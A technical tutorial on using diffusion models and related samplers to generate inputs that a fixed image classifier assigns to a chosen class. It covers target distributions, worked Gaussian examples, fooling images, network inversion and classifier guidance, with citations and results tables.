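# Generating inputs that a trained classifier assigns to a chosen class using diffusion models

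## Classifiers, class regions and diffusion models

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it labels a large collection of example images correctly. The trained network assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can therefore study the network by picking a label, generating inputs that receive it, and looking at them. The network under study is called the subject classifier, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The inputs come from a second network, a diffusion model, which has learned from data to generate realistic images.

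### Logits, probabilities and class regions

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit, written $a_c(x)$ for class $c$ and input $x$. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{a_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}$$

The label is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. The class region of $c$ is the set of all inputs that get the label $c$, regardless of the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, an input can belong to a region even if its largest probability is barely above 0.1.

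Class regions are very large. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel there are $256^{784}$ possible images, about $10^{1888}$, and a digit classifier divides all of them among ten labels. At least one region therefore holds more than $10^{1887}$ images, while the MNIST training set has 60,000. Class regions are also large because a linear layer that turns 784 pixel values into ten logits has at least 774 independent directions of change that it maps to zero (its null space), and an image can move any distance along them without changing the logits. Training adds to this by rewarding the network for giving the same label to a digit and to the same digit drawn slightly to the left, a property called invariance.

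To move an input into a class region one usually follows a gradient, and it matters which quantity the gradient raises. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, raised the logit. Their reason was that a class's probability can also go up because the other logits go down, and the images they made by raising the probability were less clear. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, prefer the logarithm of the probability. Raising the "hartebeest" logit, they point out, is likely to raise the logit of "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and sometimes raises it further, in which case the image is not in the hartebeest region at all. They suspect that the earlier poor results were a numerical problem. The gradient of the probability contains the probability itself as a factor, so it nearly vanishes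 when the starting image scores close to zero. Taking the logarithm removes that factor:

$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x a_c(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x a_j(x)$$

For sampling from a class region theirs is the better argument, because membership depends on beating the other logits.

Choosing which inputs in a class region to examine also requires a prior, a distribution that gives realistic inputs high probability and all others low probability. A pretrained diffusion model can serve as this prior.

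### How a diffusion model works

The standard construction, as Strümke and Langseth (2023) set it out in *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models*, begins by destroying images. Take a clean image $x_0$. At each of $T$ steps, shrink the pixel values slightly and add a little Gaussian noise, with a small number $\beta_t$ controlling how much. The steps combine into a single formula, so one can jump straight to any noise level:

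$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. A common choice is 1,000 steps with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the image is scaled down to about 0.6% of its original strength, so the result is practically all noise.

The network is trained to reverse this noising process, which itself has nothing to learn. In each round, the training program picks an image, a random step $t$ and some random noise, and computes $x_t$ from the formula. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added.

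A network trained this way has in effect learned the score. Write $p_t$ for the density of noisy images at step $t$, that is, how likely each noisy image is. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

$$s(x,t)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$$

The score has one entry per pixel and points in the direction in which a small change to the image increases its probability density fastest. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the score is useful because using it avoids computing the constant that makes a density over images integrate to one. That constant is intractable, but it disappears when one takes the gradient of the log density. The noise prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average noise given the noisy image. Dividing this average by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the score, so a model trained to predict noise also provides an estimate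 of the score.

To generate an image, start from pure noise $x_T$ and repeat one small step until $t$ reaches zero. In terms of the score the step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\bigl(x_t+\beta_t\,s(x_t,t)\bigr)+\sqrt{\tilde\beta_t}\;z$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, left out at the last step, and $\tilde\beta_t$ is a fixed variance slightly smaller than $\beta_t$. Each step moves the image a little towards more probable images and then jostles it. The jostling has visible effects. Strümke and Langseth ran the procedure on a one-dimensional problem whose data form two peaks, and runs from the same starting value ended up at both. A deterministic variant omits the fresh noise, and there the starting noise alone fixes the result.

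Diffusion models use many noise levels because no single level works. Lai and colleagues describe problems at both extremes. With little noise, the regions between clusters of data are nearly empty, so the score there is unreliable and a sampler gets stuck in whichever cluster it reaches first. With heavy noise, the sampler moves freely but can recover only coarse structure. Going from heavy to light noise settles the layout of an image before its details.

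### Tweedie's estimate

Halfway through denoising, the current image is still a mixture of picture and static. One often wants to know where it is heading, and the score supplies an answer in a single step. Tweedie's estimate is the average clean image given the noisy one. *Don't Play Favorites*, a 2023 paper on diffusion sampling, gives it in the scaled form that fits the noising formula above:

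$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,s(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The proof takes a few lines, which *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) writes out for the simpler case where noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added without shrinking. The density of $x_t$ given a particular $x_0$ is a Gaussian centred on $x_0$, and differentiating it with respect to $x_t$ brings down a factor $(x_0-x_t)/\sigma^2$. Average that factor over every clean image that could have produced $x_t$, weighting each by its probability, and the result is the score:

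$$s(x_t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]-x_t}{\sigma^2}$$

Rearranging gives the estimate, $x_t+\sigma^2 s(x_t)$.

Because Tweedie's estimate is an average, it may not be a possible data point. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, $-1$ and $+1$. The formula then gives $\tanh(x_t/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.3$, a noisy value of 0.5 gives an estimate of almost exactly 1, which is almost certainly the original value. With $\sigma=1$, the same noisy value gives 0.46, which is neither of the two values. Similarly, the estimate for an image is a blur of many pictures early in denoising and looks like a finished picture only later. This matters for any method that passes the estimate to a classifier trained on sharp images.

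### Older methods, and what happens without a prior

Work on producing inputs for a chosen output goes back to 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and others used gradient ascent to adjust an input so that it maximised the activation of one unit in a network, a method called activation maximisation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to the classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, with a penalty on large pixel values. Others added hand-made regularisers, such as blurring or jittering the image between steps, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. These improved local texture, but a "bell pepper" image might still show several scattered pieces of pepper. In 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* replaced these regularisers with a generator network trained to produce realistic images, and searched over the generator's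 inputs instead of pixels. Diffusion models have since taken over the generator's role. For example, *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are kept fixed, produce images with a high score for the chosen class.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues puts most of these methods into one update rule:

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon_1\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)+\epsilon_2\nabla_x\log p(x)+\text{noise}$$

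The first gradient comes from the classifier. The second is the score of the prior $p(x)$, the kind of quantity a diffusion model learns. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero treats every arrangement of pixels as equally likely. Very few arrangements form a recognizable image, so the results don't either.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images by random mutation, keeping whichever scored highest for each class. Against an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce unrecognisable static that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well against an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, though 45 classes reached 99%. This was due more to the search than to the network, because an encoding that favours regular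 patterns raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and the images were still unrecognisable. Retraining the MNIST network with the fooling images in a class of their own didn't help, because evolution soon found new ones.

Some of the patterned images contained features of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", or the orange of the animal and the blue of water for "starfish". People who already know the label can often see what the network responded to, but they would not guess the label from the image alone.

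### Inverting a classifier directly

*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to solve for an input that produces specified output probabilities, without using a prior.

Their forward method works on any architecture. It starts from a random image and uses root finding to solve $F(x)=y$ for $x$. The solver is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which runs for up to 30 iterations. To speed it up, the method uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of $F(x)$ with respect to each pixel. It then runs the resulting image through the network to check the output. Different random starts lead to different solutions.

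The backward method inverts the network layer by layer, starting from the output, and works only for networks made of linear layers and invertible activation functions. It first inverts the softmax by taking the logarithms of the desired probabilities and subtracting the mean logarithm. At each layer, it then inverts the activation function and applies a pseudoinverse, an approximate inverse that exists even for non-square matrices, after discarding directions the layer shrinks so much that inverting them would greatly amplify small errors. Adding a random vector from the layer's null space changes the layer's input but not its output, so each random draw gives a different image with, in principle, the same final probabilities. This method also ends with a check.

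Pattichis and colleagues tested five networks on MNIST digits:

| Network | Method | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 linear layer | backward | 91.5% |
| 2 linear layers | backward | 95.4% |
| 6 linear layers | backward | 96.9% |
| ViT-tiny (a small vision transformer) | forward | 95.7% |
| DINOv3-Base (a larger vision transformer) | forward | 99.8% |

The images shown in the paper score at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. The abstract calls this "near perfect", but it is a looser standard than the 99.99% of 2014. The images for the one-layer network still look somewhat like digits. Those for networks with two or more layers look like random noise, and those for DINOv3-Base, the most accurate of the five, look the most random.

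Two of their conclusions go further than the evidence. They attribute the growing randomness to the complexity of the networks, but they judge the randomness by eye from a single figure, and they used a different method for the transformers, which starts from a random image and may stop near it. They also write that the backward method generates all possible inputs for a given output, but it misses some. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the method tries only one such constant. It also discards weak directions for stability.

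The main finding holds despite both objections, because one verified image is enough to show that a region contains static. It also shows that validation accuracy is little guide to what a region contains, since the 99.8% figure was measured on handwritten digits, which are a tiny fraction of the images the network divides among its ten labels.

### Two questions for the samples

A prior would have hidden all of that static, which is both useful and a drawback. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for units inside a vision network. Images optimised only for strong activation drift towards high-frequency noise, while those optimised only to look natural become generic pictures unrelated to the unit. The 2019 survey also warns that, with a powerful prior, a feature in a generated image may come from the network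 under study, the prior, or both.

Retrieving real photographs that the classifier assigns to the class avoids the need for a generator. However, a finite collection may lack the images that would reveal how the classifier decides, and a photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the classifier responded to the bird or the branch.

Samples from a class region can therefore help answer two questions. The first is which inputs the classifier assigns to the class at all. These include the static, though a realistic prior hides most of it. The second is which realistic inputs the classifier assigns to the class. Answering it requires deciding what counts as realistic and how much weight realism should carry against the classifier's output. Both choices are built into the target distribution, which the sampler is meant to draw from.

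## Choosing the distribution to sample from

As before, $p(x)$ is the prior and $p(c\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class. We write $R_c$ for the class region. The table lists five possible target distributions, with each density given up to a normalizing constant.

| Target | Density, up to a constant | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the class region | $1$ inside $R_c$, $0$ outside | What does the region mostly consist of if every possible input counts equally? |
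| Cut-off prior | $p(x)$ inside $R_c$, $0$ outside | Which realistic inputs get the label? |
| Posterior | $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$ | What would the class look like if the classifier's probabilities were correct? |
| Sharpened posterior | $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^s$ with $s>1$ | Which realistic inputs get the label with high confidence? |
| Chosen confidence | $p(x)$ restricted to inputs with $p(c\mid x)=t$ | Which realistic inputs leave the classifier exactly this sure? |

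To sample from the cut-off prior, we draw an input from the prior and keep it if the classifier labels it $c$. To sample from the posterior, we draw an input from the prior, pick a label at random using the classifier's probabilities for that input, and keep the input if the label is $c$. With two classes, if the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.4 for $c$, the first procedure always rejects it, while the second keeps it 40% of the time.

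Both recipes are slow when the label is rare under the prior. Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, faced the same problem with rare events in a climate model. They steered a population of weighted samples towards the event and estimated probabilities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ with 9 to 1,413 times less work than plain sampling. Pushing samples softly towards the target set takes less work, but *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) warns that soft methods can produce samples outside it. With a classifier, one can check every label at the end and discard the failures. The remaining samples all lie in the set, but they may not follow the prior restricted to it.

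### What the exponent does

The sharpened posterior looks like an arbitrary modification of Bayes' rule, but it is the exact solution to a trade-off. Suppose a sampler may use any distribution $q$. It earns the average log probability of the class, and it pays for departing from the prior, with the departure measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise:

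$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(c\mid x)]-\frac1s\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof for a general reward. With the log probability as the reward, let $q^*$ be the sharpened posterior and $Z$ its normalising constant. Substituting the definition of $q^*$ gives

$$J(q)=\frac1s\log Z-\frac1s\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is optimal when $q=q^*$. A larger $s$ lowers the relative penalty for departing from the prior, so unrealistic inputs are penalized less.

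At $s=0$ the target is the prior, and at $s=1$ it is the posterior. As $s$ grows without limit, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs that the prior allows, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes for rewards in general. Removing the KL term lets an optimiser exploit flaws in the scoring model or collapse onto a few high-scoring samples, according to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026). The high-scoring static in the previous section is an example of exploiting such flaws. In guided diffusion sampling, $s$ appears as the guidance scale.

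### A worked example with two Gaussians

Let inputs be single numbers. The prior is an equal mixture of two bell curves, $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, where $N(m,1)$ has mean $m$ and variance 1. The true members of the chosen class come from the curve at $2$. The classifier is

$$p(c\mid x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

so the class region is everything above zero.

The density of $N(-2,1)$ at $x$ is $e^{-4x}$ times the density of $N(2,1)$ there. The prior is therefore

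$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,N(x;2,1)\,\bigl(1+e^{-4x}\bigr)$$

Multiplying by the classifier's probability cancels the bracket and leaves $\tfrac12 N(x;2,1)$, so the posterior is exactly $N(2,1)$. It matches the true class distribution because the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for this prior. But 2.3% of $N(2,1)$ lies below zero, two standard deviations under its mean, so the classifier gives 2.3% of perfectly drawn samples the other label. Anyone who expects every posterior sample to lie in the class region will mistake these for sampler failures.

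The cut-off prior has no such samples. However, 2.3% of the curve at $-2$ lies to the right of zero, so 2.3% of the cut-off prior's samples come from the wrong curve, because the two halves of the prior are equal and symmetric. These samples are realistic inputs that the classifier mislabels, and finding such inputs is often the goal.

Uniform sampling needs a bounded input space, such as the interval from $-10$ to $10$. The class region then runs from $0$ to $10$, and half the samples exceed $5$, whereas the prior puts only 0.07% of its probability above $5$. The result also depends on the interval. Between $-100$ and $100$, 95% of the samples would exceed $5$. Pixel brightness is naturally bounded, but a uniform distribution over brightness values still changes if one stores brightness on a different scale.

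For the sharpened posterior, the same cancellation leaves $N(x;2,1)$ times $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)^{s-1}$. At $s=2$ the share of samples below zero falls from 2.3% to 0.6%. At $s=10$ it is below 0.001%, while the mean has moved only from $2$ to $2.19$. Larger exponents have little further effect because the probability is already close to one over most of the region. The factor $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)^s$ only suppresses values below roughly $\tfrac14\ln s$, so driving samples above $2$ would take $s\approx3{,}000$.

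This saturation depends on using the log probability. If the reward is the logit, here $4x$, the target at $s=1$ becomes $p(x)\,e^{4x}$. This is almost exactly $N(6,1)$, centred four standard deviations beyond the nearest peak of the data, because the logit keeps rewarding larger $x$ even after the classifier is nearly certain of the label.

Finally, only one input has a confidence of exactly 0.5, namely $x=0$.

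### Moving the boundary

Shifting the classifier to $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4(x-1))$ puts its boundary at $x=1$. Accuracy on the same data drops from 97.7% to 92.0%, because the classifier now rejects 16% of the true class.

| Quantity | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior: samples with the other label | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Posterior: mean | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Cut-off prior: samples from the wrong curve | 2.3% | 0.16% |
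| Uniform up to 10: samples above 5 | 50% | 56% |
| Input with confidence 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior density at that input | 0.054 | 0.123 |

The posterior no longer matches the true class's distribution, $N(2,1)$. About 16% of the true class lies below $1$, but only 4.0% of the posterior does. Among 50 samples, that means about two below $1$ instead of eight, and a person who sees only these samples has no samples from the true class to compare them with.

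With the cut-off prior, judging a classifier by how clean its samples look is misleading here. The worse classifier gives purer samples because, in rejecting borderline members of the class, it also rejects nearly all the inputs that don't belong to it. Samples from the class's region show only what the classifier includes, so seeing what it leaves out requires sampling the other label's region too.

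The change is clearest for the target with confidence 0.5, whose samples move by a full unit. The prior density at the boundary also more than doubles, so the new boundary runs through inputs that actually occur.

### Counting every possible image

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, studied how a classifier's outputs are distributed over its whole input space, with every image weighted equally. They trained binary classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones and estimated how many of the $256^{784}$ possible images produce each logit, where a positive logit means "one".

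Drawing images at random would never answer this, because random images nearly all land on similar logits. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, gets around the problem by steering away from outputs it has already seen:

1. Divide the logits into bins and start with an estimate $S=0$ for the logarithm of the number of images in each bin.
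2. Propose a change to the current image. Accept it readily if the new image falls in a bin with a lower $S$, and reluctantly if the new $S$ is higher.
3. Add a fixed amount to the $S$ of the bin where the image ends up.
4. Once the sampler has visited all bins about equally often, halve the amount and start a new round, keeping $S$.

If a common bin has a million times as many images as a rare one, the sampler eventually visits each image in the common bin a million times less often. It therefore visits the two bins equally often, and $S$ holds the logarithm of the ratio. Samples from one bin are uniform over its images, but a uniform sample of the whole class region requires reweighting the bins by their image counts.

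The original algorithm changes random pixels, which rarely changes the logit of an image of static. Liu, Li and their colleagues instead used the network's gradient to choose pixel changes likely to reach less-visited bins. They checked the method on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, where a computer can list all $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, inputs. The estimated histogram matched the full count almost exactly. On full-sized digits, the original algorithm covered only logits from about $-55$ to $-53$ after 60 million steps and ten days, while the gradient version covered $-55$ to $18$ within two rounds.

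The main subject was a small convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy. Its histogram peaked at a logit of about $-55$, so the network confidently classifies almost every possible image as a "zero". Real test digits had logits between $-20$ and $12$. Liu and colleagues drew 200 images from each group of neighbouring bins and found no recognisable digits in the strongly positive or strongly negative groups they inspected. The images had more black background as the logit rose, which suggests that the network relied more on background darkness than on digit shape.

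The counts are unreliable. The histogram implies that images with a logit of $18$ are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of $e^{5500}$, but only about $e^{4347}$ images exist. The paper does not prove that the combined method converges, and a larger network, ResNet-18, had not converged when the experiments ended. The finding about unrecognisable images comes from looking at samples, so it does not depend on the counts being accurate.

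In a follow-up later that year, *OMNIINPUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the histogram to estimate the classifier's precision over all possible inputs, meaning the share of images labelled "one" that people would also call a one. They asked people to score how much the images in each bin looked like a "one", then averaged the scores with each bin weighted by its estimated size. The small convolutional network's precision was almost zero, and it stayed near zero when noise was added to the training images, even though this raised test accuracy to 99.33%. A ResNet trained with noise did much better. At logits from 40 to 43, its images scored between 0.83 and 0.90 and looked like noisy images of a "one", so a high-scoring region does not have to be filled with static. On colour photographs of aeroplanes and cars, though, a ResNet with 93.34% accuracy again produced images that people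 could not recognise.

It is hard to accept Liu and colleagues' justification for the equal weighting, which is that every possible input is equally important for evaluating a model. A digit reader in a post office never receives random pixels, and an attacker who sends it static needs only one image that works, so the number of such images doesn't matter to the attack. The uniform target is useful for the narrower purpose of showing how little of the region the training data constrained.

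### Choosing a confidence under a realistic prior

An earlier method, Bayes-TrEx (also called Bayes-Probe; Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), instead kept to realistic inputs. The user specifies a target confidence, such as equal probabilities for the digits 1 and 7, and the method samples inputs that produce it, using a chosen prior.

For handwritten digits the prior was a generator $g$ that turns a short random vector $z$ into an image. They trained two kinds. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and its images are blurry. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones, and its images are sharper. The set of images with exactly the requested confidence is usually too thin for a sampler to hit, so Booth, Zhou and their colleagues widened it. For a single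 class with target confidence $t$, they sampled $z$ from

$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(p(c\mid g(z))-t\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=0.05$$

using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through the space of $z$ and spend more time where the density is higher.

In the two-Gaussian example, a target of $t=0.5$ gives samples within about $0.05$ of the boundary. A target of $t=1$ gives a soft version of the cut-off prior, starting near $x=0.7$. Because the tolerance applies to the classifier's output, more inputs fit within it where that output changes slowly, so the method samples those regions more often. The classifier therefore affects how often each kind of input appears as well as which inputs qualify.

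The samples closely matched the target confidences. For images meant to be ambiguous between 1 and 7, the classifier's average confidence was 0.49 in each class. Only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images had confidence between 40% and 60% in two classes, and they covered 10 pairs of digits. Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs.

Leaving a class out of the prior can also reveal confident mistakes. If the generator was trained without 1s, every image that the classifier confidently labels a 1 is an error, and several of these were thin 8s. The test set is a poor place to look for such errors, because of 84 digits that the classifier got wrong with at least 85% confidence, 60 were mislabeled in the dataset. A classifier for computer-rendered scenes of simple solids predicted with 97.1% confidence that a scene of cylinders and cubes contained a sphere. Removing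 one small red cylinder cut that confidence to 0.1%.

The ambiguous digits came from the VAE. With the sharper GAN, the search for ambiguous images rarely succeeded, either because the sampler could not move well through the GAN's codes or because the classifier rarely gives two digits similar probabilities on sharp images. To find out which, Booth, Zhou and their colleagues trained another classifier to give two digits similar probabilities on every image. Sampling with the GAN then worked for all ten pairs they tried, and they concluded that sharp images were rarely ambiguous to the original classifier. The test is weaker than they suggest, because finding ambiguous images when every image is ambiguous doesn't show that the sampler can find them when they are rare. In either case, the blurriness of the successful examples comes largely from the VAE.

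One of their comparisons involved two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to MNIST. The adapted classifier was more accurate on MNIST overall (71% against 61%), but it was right on only 72 of its 100 high-confidence samples, while the other was right on 80 of its 100. They took this as a sign that the adapted classifier was overconfident. With so few samples, a gap of eight could easily be chance, although the adapted classifier did get all ten of its confident "ones" wrong.

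### Other questions, other targets

*Generating Samples to Question Trained Models* (Kıral, Aydın and Birbil, 2025) generalises the idea. The user writes a question as a loss $G(x)$ that is low for inputs that answer it, then samples from a density proportional to $e^{-G(x)/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the samples on inputs with low loss. If $G(x)=-\log p(c\mid x)$, the density is proportional to $p(c\mid x)^s$, with $s=1/\tau$ and a uniform prior over inputs. One other loss favours inputs on which two models disagree. Two credit-risk models that agreed on 94.5% of test cases disagreed on every sample generated with this loss. Another favours inputs whose predicted label changes after a small change to the weights.

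The uniform prior makes some of these results hard to interpret. Kıral and colleagues generated 500 credit applicants near a neural network's decision boundary, with an average predicted probability of 0.525. Most had a credit history of around 400 months, while real applicants' histories varied far more. They infer that long credit histories are ambiguous for the network. But the sampler only had to keep each feature within the range seen in the data, so it could combine a 400-month credit history with other values that no applicant with such a history has. These samples may well lie on parts of the boundary where there are no real applicants. Kıral and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the links between features can make the samples unrepresentative.

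For images, they restored a realistic prior by sampling the ten-number code of a VAE. Bayes-TrEx also relied on short codes, which Booth, Zhou and their colleagues name as a practical limit, because MCMC works poorly when $z$ has many dimensions. A diffusion model starts from noise with as many entries as the image has pixels, so running the same search over its starting noise would be far harder. Instead, a classifier can influence the image at every denoising step.

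## Guiding generation with a classifier trained on noisy inputs

Classifier guidance steers denoising towards a class using the gradient of a classifier, which gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image makes the class more likely. Sampling requires this direction at every noise level, so the method uses a noise-aware classifier, a network trained to predict the label from images at all of those levels. The diffusion model's weights do not change.

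### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Let $p_t(c\mid x_t)$ be the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ came from a clean image of class $c$. Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images of that class:

$$p_t(x_t\mid c)=\frac{p_t(x_t)\,p_t(c\mid x_t)}{p(c)}$$

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(c)$ does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla\log p_t(c\mid x_t)$$

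The left side is the score that a diffusion model trained only on class $c$ would learn. The first term on the right is the score of the existing, unconditional model. Only the last term is missing, and a noise-aware classifier can estimate it. Lai and colleagues describe training this classifier by adding noise at some level $t$ to a labelled image and teaching the network to predict the original label from the noisy image and $t$. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the log probability that the network gives to the correct label.

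Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made this work at the scale of ImageNet. An ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Conditioning on the class multiplies that Gaussian by $p(c\mid x_{t-1})$, and nobody can sample the product exactly. But the step is short, so the log probability is nearly a straight line over the range where the Gaussian has any weight. Call its slope $g$. Completing the square gives

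$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+(x-\mu)^\top g=-\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{const}$$

This is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by $\Sigma g$. The full procedure, with a guidance scale $s$ that multiplies the shift, is:

1. Choose a class $c$ and a scale $s$, and draw $x_T$ from pure Gaussian noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ and $t$ to get $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
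3. Run the noise-aware classifier on $x_t$ and $t$, and backpropagate to get $g=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$.
4. Draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu+s\Sigma g$ and variance $\Sigma$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $t$ reaches zero.

The derivation takes the slope at $\mu$ and the algorithm takes it at $x_t$, which makes little difference when steps are short. Deterministic samplers draw no noise, so there is no Gaussian to shift, and one instead subtracts $s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$ from the predicted noise. Guidance takes a lot of computation with either kind of sampler because, as *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, it needs a classifier that works at every timestep and backpropagates through that classifier at every step.

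### What the guidance scale does

With $s=1$ the update follows Bayes' rule, so it targets the posterior, which is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$. In the two-Gaussian example from the previous section, adding noise turns the prior into an equal mixture of $N(-2a,1)$ and $N(2a,1)$, where $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the exact noise-aware classifier is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4ax_t)$. Near pure noise, $a$ is close to zero and the classifier returns about 0.5 for any likely input, so guidance starts out weak. In the limit of many small steps, the deterministic sampler moves every starting value up by exactly 2, which turns the starting noise, $N(0,1)$, into the posterior, $N(2,1)$.

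A larger scale $s$ gives the classifier's gradient more weight. Since $s\nabla\log p=\nabla\log p^s$, the sampler appears to be using a sharper classifier, which favours inputs classified with high confidence. Ambiguous and unusual members of the class become rarer, so the samples match the label better but vary less.

In practice, Dhariwal and Nichol found a scale of 1 too weak. When they used it with an unconditional ImageNet model, the classifier assigned the intended class a probability of about 50% on the finished images, but the images did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced recognisable images. The table gives their results at 256 by 256 pixels. FID measures the distance between the feature distributions of generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones,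 and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

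The FID of 4.59 was an important result in 2021 because it beat the 6.95 scored by BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN. It came from a class-conditional diffusion model, which takes the label as an input. Such a model already samples from something close to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$, so adding a classifier at scale 1 counts the label twice and aims at roughly $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^2$. This works for making pictures but not for finding out what the classifier has learned, because the diffusion model has also learned about the class from the labels and could have supplied any feature in the samples. The unconditional model is the better prior for studying a classifier, despite its worse FID.

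*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance lowers the average of $1/p(c\mid x)$ over the samples. This quantity is 100 for a sample with probability 0.01 and about 1.1 for one with probability 0.9, so the result mainly means that fewer samples have very low $p(c\mid x)$, though guidance can still lower it for individual samples.

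### Why larger scales miss the sharpened target

It is tempting to conclude that guidance at scale $s$ samples from the sharpened posterior, $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^s$. It doesn't, as *REPA-G* (2026) notes for reward-weighted targets in general. The reason is the order in which guidance averages and sharpens. A noisy image could have come from many clean images, and the exact noise-aware probability is the average of $p(c\mid x_0)$ over all of them. Guidance scales the gradient of the log of that average:

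$$s\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(c\mid x_0)\mid x_t\bigr]$$

To reach the sharpened posterior, one must raise each probability to the power $s$ first and average afterwards:

$$\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(c\mid x_0)^s\mid x_t\bigr]$$

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the general rule that the score for a reward-weighted target is the pretrained score plus the gradient of a value function. Here, the value function is the log of the second average. The two expressions agree when $s=1$ or when no noise is left, but they can differ greatly at high noise.

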